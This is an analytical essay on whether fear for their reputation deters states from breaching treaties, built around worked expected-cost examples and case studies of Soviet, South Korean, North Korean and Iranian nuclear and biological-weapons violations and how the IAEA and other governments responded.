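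NATO was founded only in 1949, after a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin. Both would have alarmed western Europe even without the Yalta declaration. The earlier breaches seem to have persuaded Truman to expect the worst, but Soviet power and later Soviet actions probably did more to create the alliance.

The fear the Soviet Union caused did it great harm. By 1982, according to Walt's figures, the United States and its allies produced 62.8 per cent of the world's economic output, compared with 19.3 per cent for the Soviet Union and its allies. But the Soviet Union kept control of most of eastern Europe for four decades, and Leffler suggests that this seemed worth the harm because complying with the agreements might have put hostile governments on its borders.

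Soviet leaders cared about appearing to obey the law. When they invaded Hungary in 1956, they could point to a request from a rival government, which the Hungarian party leader János Kádár had just formed and announced. In Czechoslovakia in 1968, they apparently planned to set up a government that would make a similar request. They couldn't find enough support for one, but by then they had already sent in the troops. Concern for their reputation affected how they presented the invasions but didn't prevent them.

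### When a violator can ignore its reputation

Other states may be too weak to act on their fear. The United States intervened repeatedly in Latin America during the Cold War, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had used force illegally by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Latin American governments still tended to side with the United States. Blandford explains that most were too weak, and too far from other powerful allies, to resist.

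The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 also had milder consequences than his theory might suggest. The Security Council had not explicitly authorised it, and many commentators considered it illegal. Turkey and Saudi Arabia denied the United States bases and transport rights, and other governments coordinated their diplomacy against American policy, but they did not form a military alliance against it. Blandford suggests reasons including the complexity of the legal questions, America's distance from the other major powers and its long record as a fairly benign ally. He also notes that many states relied on American protection and had no rival superpower to join. With so many possible explanations, the case is a weak test of the theory, but states' dependence on a rule-breaker is a serious problem for deterring catastrophic breaches.

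A state might become dominant by breaking a rule. Suppose a government secretly develops a weapon that nobody can defend against. Once the weapon works, the government may no longer need other states' votes, bases or trade, and an alliance against it may come too late. The breach could also end in a disaster that leaves nobody able to punish the violator, for example if an engineered germ escaped and killed most people everywhere. In either case, the violator would avoid the reputational loss that was meant to deter it.

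Most breaches of the Cold War arms treaties, such as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, could not have disarmed the other side, because the treaties left both sides with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Blandford therefore thinks that a serious breach would mainly have revealed hostile intentions, and the other side could still have responded. His theory is more convincing for these breaches than for one that could disarm everyone else.

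### How much harder must the audience punish?

In the earlier example, a breach had an expected reputational cost, *p* × *a* × *L*, of 36. Suppose the breach also has a probability *w* = 0.3 of giving the violator a decisive advantage and a probability *z* = 0.1 of ending in total ruin. The violator suffers no reputational loss in either case, so the expected cost becomes:

(1 − *w* − *z*) × *p* × *a* × *L* = 0.6 × 36 = 21.6

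An expected cost of 21.6 is barely enough to deter a breach that gains 20. But if other states punish a grave breach twice as hard as an ordinary one, the expected cost rises to 43.2, which is more than the original 36. Catastrophic stakes therefore increase the expected reputational cost only if the punishment is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as severe as usual.

Even then, deterrence may weaken, because the gain from a grave breach, *G*, is usually larger too. If *G* rises from 20 to 60, other states must punish the breach about 2.8 times as hard for the cost to equal the gain, and five times as hard to keep the same ratio of cost to gain as for the ordinary breach.

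Others may not have that much cooperation to withdraw. The violator in the example loses benefits worth 10 a year, and if those are most of what it receives from others, they can't take away benefits worth 50. Hostile alliances and rearmament don't have this limit, because they create new dangers for the violator as well as removing old benefits. This is the strongest reason to think Blandford's theory matters when the stakes are catastrophic.

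Rearmament can also make a decisive advantage less likely. If rivals discover the breach early and arm in time to cut that probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected cost rises from 21.6 to 28.8, even if they punish no harder than usual. The breach also becomes less attractive. If they discover it only after the weapon works, they may be unable to arm in time or punish the breach.

The calculation assumes that a breach ending in neither dominance nor ruin is as easy to hide as an ordinary one, but such a failed attempt might be far more visible. If detection and blame were certain in those cases, the expected cost would be 0.6 × 90 = 54.

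### Reputation needs a future

Guzman points out that a state that expects few future negotiations has less reason to protect its reputation. Fear of a catastrophe caused by someone else can have the same effect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a war or an engineered pandemic will permanently end normal relations between states. Its discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total loss from a bad reputation drops from 90 to 42.6, and the expected loss from an ordinary breach drops from 36 to 17.1, which is no longer enough to deter a breach that gains 20. A government that thinks the world is becoming more dangerous may therefore have less reason to keep its promises, and each serious breach could make the next one harder to deter.

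Only the most extreme catastrophes would leave nobody to punish the violator. After a pandemic like that of 1918, governments and voters could still punish whoever had caused it, and would probably be much angrier than after an ordinary breach. The violator's expected reputational cost could then be far higher than usual, provided that it had gained no decisive advantage and investigators could establish who was responsible.

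### Fear of the catastrophe itself

A government may also hold back because it would suffer in the catastrophe, and it would have this reason even if its reputation didn't matter. Guzman gives the less extreme example of a state that respects an agreed border because crossing it would probably lead to war.

Suppose the government in the worked example values its own survival at 500. A 10 per cent chance of ruin then carries an expected loss of 50, more than twice the reputational cost of 21.6. Together they come to 71.6, enough to deter a breach that gains 60. But if the government thinks the chance of ruin is only 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 5. The reputational cost rises slightly to 24.8, because the government now thinks it more likely that someone will be left to punish it. The total is then 29.8, less than the gain of 60, so the government breaks the rule.

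Fear of the catastrophe therefore restrains only those who believe it could happen and don't want it to. If ten governments face the same choice and estimate the danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, perhaps because it has misjudged the risk. The prospect of losing allies could still restrain that government, even if it doesn't believe the danger is real, as long as it believes that other states do and will turn against it for taking the risk.

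## Does a deliberate breach cost more than an accidental one?

Investors punish companies much more for falsifying their accounts than for getting them wrong by mistake. When a company issues a restatement, which corrects accounts it has already published, it may be fixing an honest error or an irregularity, meaning that someone misreported the figures on purpose. In *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, Leone, Hennes and Miller (2008) found that share prices fell 14 per cent when a company announced an irregularity and 2 per cent when it announced an error. Most of the irregularities led to class-action lawsuits alleging fraud, but only one of the errors did.

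Reputation accounts for only part of the 12-point gap. Investors were probably also allowing for the lawsuits, and people who falsify accounts may misstate them by more than people who make mistakes. But researchers have to infer intent from outward signs, and if they mistook some well-hidden frauds for errors, the true gap could be larger.

A later study measured trust more directly, by how strongly investors responded to a company's subsequent profit announcements. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reports that after a restatement involving irregularities, investors responded less strongly for 11 quarters, or almost three years. This damage was almost purely reputational, since investors had become less willing to believe the company's figures. Because the damage was temporary, it is a weaker deterrent.

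In *A changing of the guard*, Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues (2006) found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave after a material restatement as those at similar firms that had not restated. But they did not separate dishonest executives from careless ones, and Leone and colleagues show that grouping the two together distorts conclusions about who leaves and why.

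### Are most broken treaties honest mistakes?

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They attribute most apparent breaches to vague wording, a government's lack of money or expertise, or the time that large social and economic changes take. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that didn't know how to collect the data. Punishing them would not have taught them how, so Chayes and Chayes recommend technical help, money and negotiation. Political scientists call this approach the management school.

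They base their claim that wilful breaches are rare largely on what they call "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". They accept that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that even a high rate of compliance would prove little. They imagine a school board member who cuts rehearsals, counts the orchestra's mistakes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals were a waste of money. The orchestra may simply have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties that require little change. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it,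 and they argue that deep treaties need punishment for violations.

In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them. Each is tempted to cheat, and if one does, the other restores its own tariffs for a fixed number of periods. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. The general rule is that the punishment must take at least as much from the violator as the violator gained by cheating, regardless of the harm to others.

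Downs and colleagues also give examples of breaches that seem deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships in the 1920s and 1930s. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. They quote the historian Robert Kaufman, who concluded that Japan broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". The United States missed most of these breaches, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

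Oil tankers are a more hopeful example. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for these tanks in port and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. Because the new rules made breaches easier to detect as well as more expensive, the case is evidence for inspection as much as for punishment.

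### What to do about the malicious few

The two schools disagree mainly about how common malicious breaches are. Chayes and Chayes accept excuses only from governments acting in good faith, and note that states have responded severely to signs of cheating on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also expected a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, to provoke "a hostile reaction across the board". But the reaction was milder when the Soviet Union built its radar at Krasnoyarsk, which they say was widely regarded as a deliberate and egregious breach. The United States made further arms agreements depend on resolving the dispute, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout. Chayes and Chayes explain that one radar didn't threaten the treaty's basic bargain.

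Offering help with compliance does not restrain a government that understands the rule, can follow it and chooses not to. It may even give that government time or useful technology. If 99 out of 100 violators need training and the last is secretly making a germ weapon that could kill millions, helping all of them works in 99 cases but fails in the one that matters most. Punishing all 100 equally, however, gives a laboratory that has had an accident a reason to conceal it.

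The wording of a rule can make it easier to tell a deliberate breach from an accidental one. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so a government that conducts such a test can't claim it was unable to comply. That excuse is much more plausible when the rule requires laboratories to prevent leaks.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

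In August 2004, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment increases the proportion of uranium-235, the form that can fuel a reactor or, at high concentrations, a bomb. The scientists had made only 200 milligrams, far too little for a weapon, enriched to about 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) also describes a plutonium separation experiment in 1982 and the production of about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s. South Korea's inspection agreement required it to report all of this work, but it had not done so.

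The South Korean government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) largely accepted this and found no sign of a government plan to obtain weapons material. But a diplomatic source quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past* thought more senior officials had probably known, because the laser work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment, and South Korea had previously tried to deceive the IAEA. Vague rules are a poor excuse for some of the conduct, such as South Korea's 1983 report that the fuel from the plutonium experiment was unirradiated, when it had spent 82 days in a reactor.

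The IAEA's governing board called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" in a conclusion published on 26 November (IAEA, 2004). It did not declare South Korea non-compliant, which would have obliged it to report the case to the United Nations Security Council. Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections department at the time, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that South Korea clearly was non-compliant.

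Goldschmidt describes a major diplomatic campaign by South Korea to avoid a referral, and Western diplomats quoted by the newspaper Dawn said Seoul "would lose face" if the board referred it. The board's leniency therefore spared the government damage to its reputation, which it seems to have taken seriously.

### Why the board was lenient

Much of the South Korean cooperation that the board praised came late. IAEA inspectors found traces of plutonium in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. It refused to let inspectors visit its laser research centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. In February 2004, its Additional Protocol took effect, which gave inspectors wider powers. Kang and colleagues think the scientists confessed to their ministry that June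 because they expected the new inspections to expose them. The August declaration still left out some of the uranium work.

If violators can escape blame by confessing shortly before inspectors catch them, they have less reason to comply. But refusing them any credit would discourage them from confessing.

Two other cases suggest that disclosure was not the main reason for the board's decision. Early in 2005, the board considered Egypt's failure to report nuclear material and experiments. Egypt had not come forward before the IAEA found clues in published documents, yet the board again made no finding of non-compliance. Libya volunteered in December 2003 that it had a secret weapons programme, and the board still found it non-compliant. The board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended it for correcting its breaches. The United States lifted some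 of its sanctions the following month.

South Korea and Egypt had both worked with small quantities of nuclear material, and the IAEA had found no sign of military involvement in either country. The board's decision not to find them in non-compliance therefore seems to owe more to the scale and apparent purpose of the work than to disclosure. Disclosure may have mattered more afterwards, since Libya confessed to a much graver breach and was soon on better terms with the West. But Libya also gave up its programme, so other governments were not rewarding the confession alone.

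South Korea's alliance with the United States may also have helped it. The American delegate applauded its corrective actions, while a diplomat from a non-aligned country complained that "Allies of the U.S. can do what they want", according to China Daily (2004). But South Korea's envoy said in the same report that none of the 21 countries that spoke at the meeting had asked for a referral. If he was right, the leniency extended well beyond South Korea's allies.

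According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2004), hardline American officials, including John Bolton, a senior State Department official, wanted to take their ally South Korea to the Security Council because it would prepare the way for referring Iran. Other governments had reasons to avoid a referral. Goldschmidt notes that South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, and that referring it would have been awkward when the board had not yet formally found Iran non-compliant for much more severe violations.

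Politics can influence the IAEA's decisions on non-compliance because its staff supply the evidence but governments on its board make the final judgement (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*). Goldschmidt fears that lenient decisions set precedents, and says that Iran has tried to exploit the inconsistencies. Sparing a minor violator can therefore make it harder to blame a more dangerous one.

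### Judging friends and rivals

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer offers a psychological explanation for double standards. He argues that governments tend to blame unwelcome conduct on character and put welcome conduct down to circumstances. So if a rival complies, they assume that it had no choice, and its reputation improves little. A government that expects its rivals to think badly of it whatever it does has less reason to comply for the sake of its reputation.

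Mercer's argument depends on whether observers welcome the conduct, although people often summarise it as a tendency to excuse friends and blame rivals. He would therefore expect a state's allies to blame its character for a breach they did not welcome. South Korea's experiments embarrassed the United States, which was pressing North Korea and Iran over similar work, yet the American delegate praised Seoul's "good faith". Loyalty or self-interest explains that response better than Mercer's theory does.

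Governments also judge their own conduct generously. In the 1980s, the United States checked its missile-defence tests against secret rules and declared them compliant with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Chayes and Chayes doubt that it would have accepted Soviet tests that outsiders were equally unable to check.

A government can treat the same suspicious experiment differently in two countries without being prejudiced. If it has good independent reasons to think an ally doesn't want a bomb, the experiment should worry it less there than in a hostile country. A survey experiment could help separate bias from reasonable caution by describing the same breach to everyone and varying only who committed it and why. Tomz's experiments on empty threats varied neither, so they cannot show whether voters forgive a leader whose breach looks accidental.

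### What a refused inspection reveals

Since outsiders can't observe a government's intentions, they pay close attention to whether it lets inspectors in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that other states can presume that a government refusing to cooperate has broken the underlying rule, as they do with nuclear weapons, or can make the refusal itself a violation. The second approach spares inspectors from having to prove what the government was hiding. Goldschmidt counts obstructing inspectors as a clear case of non-compliance. He argued that the IAEA could have treated its 2008 report on Syria as a report of non-compliance, because Syria had denied inspectors access and had cleared and landscaped suspected sites after they asked to visit.

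How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is hiding a deliberate breach. A guilty government would refuse a visit 60 per cent of the time, and an innocent one 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets. After a refusal, the probability of guilt is:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

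The refusal has quadrupled the estimated probability that the government is cheating, but it is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. If visits became routine and protected secrets well enough that only 2 per cent of innocent governments refused, the probability would rise to about 77 per cent. With the original refusal rates, a rival that inspectors already thought 50 per cent likely to be cheating would seem 86 per cent likely to be cheating after refusing.

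South Korea twice refused IAEA visits, and both refusals turned out to conceal undeclared work. But the visits were voluntary, so refusing them was not itself a breach. A government may also deny access for reasons unrelated to guilt. When the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to cooperate with an investigation, Iranian officials said American and Israeli strikes had made access impossible, according to OODA Loop's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*.

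A violator that expects inspectors to find the evidence anyway may do better to let them in and argue about its motives. The larger the gap between the penalties for deliberate and accidental breaches, the more it gains if others believe its excuse. Dishonest governments can therefore also use the explanations that Chayes and Chayes offer for honest breaches. Egypt said its obligations had been unclear, South Korea blamed its scientists, and the Soviet Union claimed the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet excuse was false, but the other two may have been at least partly true.

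An excuse is more credible if the government reports the breach before anyone else finds it and gives inspectors free access to people, equipment and records. After August 2004, South Korea let inspectors interview scientists, take samples and seal equipment, which would have been risky if it were still hiding a large programme. But it said no operating records remained from the plutonium experiment 22 years earlier. They could have been lost innocently in that time or destroyed on purpose.

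## What did states pay for breaking nuclear and biological weapons rules?

South Korea's small undeclared nuclear experiments did little lasting harm to its standing. The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme after promising not to, and for almost two decades its standing suffered little more than South Korea's.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the ban took effect, Soviet leaders were setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they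 had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

An anthrax outbreak that began in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Early in 1980, Western newspapers reported an explosion at a secret military site and about a thousand deaths. American intelligence agencies looked more carefully at their satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring only after these reports, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

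In an *Intelligence Assessment* from a March 1980 file, which the U.S. State Department has since published, most of the agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active germ-weapons programme at Sverdlovsk. The State Department's analysts thought the accident was evidence of weapons stocks, but not of current production. The convention bans stockpiling biological weapons as well as producing them, so even this more cautious view pointed to a breach.

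The American government asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow gave the story about the meat. Washington imposed no sanctions for the outbreak, and no government complained to the Security Council. An American press article from that November, preserved in the CIA Reading Room (1980), criticized Washington's reluctance to call Moscow to account for two glaring breaches of its treaty promises. But Washington had little cooperation left to withdraw. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter had already restricted grain sales, shelved a nuclear arms treaty and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The kind of hostile alliance that Blandford expects a frightening breach to produce also already existed in NATO.

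The meat story lasted for more than a decade. In April 1988, Einsel briefed the CIA's leadership on a public meeting about the disaster (*Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, 1988). Soviet doctors toured the United States that month to defend their account, and several prominent American scientists found it plausible, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation that disproved it. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, so the spores must have escaped from the laboratory into the air.

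By then, Britain already knew about the secret Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, had defected there in October 1989 and described it. The American and British governments protested in private, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while negotiating with him over Germany and nuclear arms. Documents that the journalist Hoffman (2010) published show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up and rebuffing the protests. The leaders kept lying to protect their reputation, but concern for it did not make them close the programme promptly.

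Boris Yeltsin had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party in 1979. In 1992, as president of Russia, he acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak and ordered an end to offensive research. Western governments responded by funding peaceful jobs for former weapons scientists. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the main military sites. The United States now accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

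The long delay would have weakened the deterrent even if exposure had been certain. In the earlier worked example, a government loses 90 if its reputation is permanently damaged. If the damage begins 17 years late, roughly the time between the convention taking effect and Yeltsin's admission, the government deciding on the breach would value that loss at only 90 × 0.9¹⁷, or about 15. The loss would matter even less to an ageing leader such as Leonid Brezhnev, who was in charge when the programme expanded and died more than nine years before Yeltsin confessed.

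### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union also broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior could help to direct a nationwide missile defence, and because such radars take years to build, the rule ensured that each side would have plenty of warning if the other was preparing one. The Soviet radar stood near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. American analysts spotted it in satellite images in 1983.

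The Soviet Union seems to have broken the treaty to save money. Its warning network had a gap to the north-east, and the sites the treaty allowed were in the far north, where building is slow and expensive. The breach was deliberate, but there is little sign that Soviet officials meant to prepare a surprise attack.

President Reagan's administration publicly accused Moscow of a violation, and opponents of arms control in Washington now had a photograph of the breach to show. The two governments still signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range land-based missiles in December 1987, while the radar was standing. The following year, the United States refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons as long as the radar stood. In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar openly violated the treaty. The Soviet Union dismantled it, and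 the two sides signed the long-range treaty, START, in July 1991. They had also been arguing about American missile defences and cruise missiles, so it is impossible to say how much the radar delayed START.

Shevardnadze made his admission in the same month that Pasechnik defected. Soviet leaders admitted to a radar that had hurt nobody, but kept lying about germ weapons that had killed dozens of their own citizens. This was largely because the radar was harder to explain away than the deaths, which they could blame on bad meat. But the radar was also unfinished and not very valuable, and giving it up removed an obstacle to a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. Admitting to the germ programme would have implicated thousands of people and revealed a much worse deception when he needed Western trust.

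### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted IAEA inspections in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to cooperate.

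North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The following year, after the Clinton administration had considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex, the two countries reached a deal. The breach had given North Korea leverage to secure a US promise of fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for freezing its plutonium programme.

The deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. Other members have never settled whether it left lawfully. The Security Council imposed no penalty for the withdrawal, and broad UN sanctions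 began only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

Five more tests followed, the last in 2017. By then, China and Russia were voting for resolutions that banned most of North Korea's exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. Its exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018, according to South Korean estimates. The political losses were smaller than those from these direct sanctions. Several countries, including Mexico, Peru and Spain, expelled the North Korean ambassador in 2017, and the United States, Japan and South Korea have since strengthened their military cooperation, much as Blandford's theory predicts. But weapons also brought Kim Jong Un attention that his father and grandfather never received, including three meetings with President Trump in 2018 and 2019.

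The sanctions on North Korea have since weakened because Russia, which had approved them, came to need North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine. That dependence made it hard for Russia to treat the country as an outcast. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the panel of experts that the UN relied on to track evasion, and later that year North Korea sent troops to support Russia. Kenyon (2026) points out in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the panel's last report had recorded Russia itself violating the sanctions in cooperation with North Korea.

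China accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade, so it could inflict much greater losses than any other country, but it has never been willing to risk the collapse of North Korea's government. North Korean officials have often pointed to Iraq and Libya, whose leaders gave up their weapons programmes and were later overthrown. A government that believes nuclear weapons keep it in power is unlikely to give them up to avoid any loss of trade or standing.

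### Iran: exposure and bargaining

Iran has been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In August 2002, an exile group revealed that Iran had built nuclear sites without telling the IAEA. American officials already knew about at least some of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), inspectors then established that Iran had imported uranium without declaring it and used some of it to test centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Iran had also enriched uranium with lasers and separated plutonium. South Korea had tried both of these too, but Iran was building full-scale enrichment plants and had repeatedly obstructed inspectors by concealing its work.

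Iran first responded by making concessions. In October 2003, it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and in return the IAEA's board did not report it to the Security Council. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also halted a secret weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of the international pressure that followed its exposure. If they were right, this is a rare case of exposure stopping work on a weapon of mass destruction. But American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq in March 2003 over its supposed weapons programmes, so Iranian leaders may have feared an invasion more than disgrace.

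The concessions didn't last. In August 2005, under a new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran resumed preparing uranium for enrichment. The board found it non-compliant that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Over the next four years, the council passed six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran ignored most of their demands. In 2009, it acknowledged that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow. Iran said it had not needed to declare the plant earlier because it had withdrawn from the relevant reporting rule in 2007, but its agreement with the IAEA did not allow it to withdraw on its own.

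American and European sanctions on Iranian oil and banks did much more damage than the UN's, and roughly halved Iran's oil exports after 2011. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after promising to negotiate an end to Iran's isolation. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Iran had much to regain by negotiating because it had sold oil around the world, whereas North Korea traded mostly with China, which protected it.

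Iran kept to the deal, but President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. The withdrawal later weakened the United States' position in the Security Council. In August 2020, the United States tried to bring back UN sanctions through the deal's snapback clause, which let any participant do so without facing a veto. Most Security Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. The UN sanctions stayed off for another five years.

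### Iran: isolation, sanctions and force

From 2019, the IAEA also asked about uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board in June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly failed to give credible answers and had tried to sanitise the sites. On 12 June, the board again found Iran non-compliant. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 21 June. Three kinds of loss followed.

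**Isolation.** The board's finding passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). A year later, the board demanded access to Iran's nuclear sites by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). In September 2026, it reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (Reuters, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, 2026). Support for censuring Iran had grown slightly, even though one of the resolution's sponsors had bombed the country. Seats on the board rotate, though, so new members may explain some of the change.

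Iran rarely responded to censure by complying. After a critical resolution in November 2024, it said it would start up more advanced centrifuges. It responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment plant. When another resolution followed that November, it ended an inspection agreement it had signed only two months earlier. Iran also kept the support of Russia and China, which both have vetoes in the Security Council. They voted against finding it non-compliant and against reporting it.

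**Sanctions.** Britain, France and Germany, which had remained in the 2015 deal, triggered "snapback", the return of UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2025. They had offered to wait if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported Iran in the vote that could have stopped snapback, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

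It is hard to tell how much the UN sanctions added, because existing measures had already crippled the Iranian economy, as RFE/RL (2025) noted. The Soufan Center's *UN Sanctions on Iran Are Reimposed* (2025) predicted that Russia and China would mostly ignore them. According to *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Russia, China and Iran maintain that the European governments had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to use snapback. The Security Council never managed to appoint the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

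**Force.** The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, a heavier physical loss than any other violator suffered. But they are a poor measure of what states suffer for breaking the treaty. The board's finding is unlikely to have caused the strikes, because Israel had attacked Iranian targets before and would hardly have planned such a campaign in the day after the finding. American officials had consistently said that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service still considers it unclear whether Iran has violated the treaty itself, as opposed to its inspection agreement. The attackers probably cared more about Iran's capabilities than about which rules it had broken.

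The attacks also made future breaches easier to hide. Before them, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or accounted for the uranium. After Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, almost all inspections stopped. That spring, American and Iranian officials said Iran had not resumed enrichment, but the IAEA could not confirm this.

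The second war paused with a ceasefire on 8 April. Fighting broke out again in June, shortly before the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. They missed its August deadline for a nuclear agreement (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). By late November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA had also noticed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran is storing enriched uranium. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran refused to discuss inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks.

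Enforcement also hurt the enforcers politically. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil, and American consumers faced higher prices. After the Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance wrote that "The reason we lost is the war", as Davenport and Rostampour (2026) report in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*. Trump said he would do it again, but Davenport and Rostampour think opposition in both parties makes another escalation unlikely. If they are right, American voters' opposition to the war has made further threats of force against Iran less credible.

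### How long did disapproval of India last?

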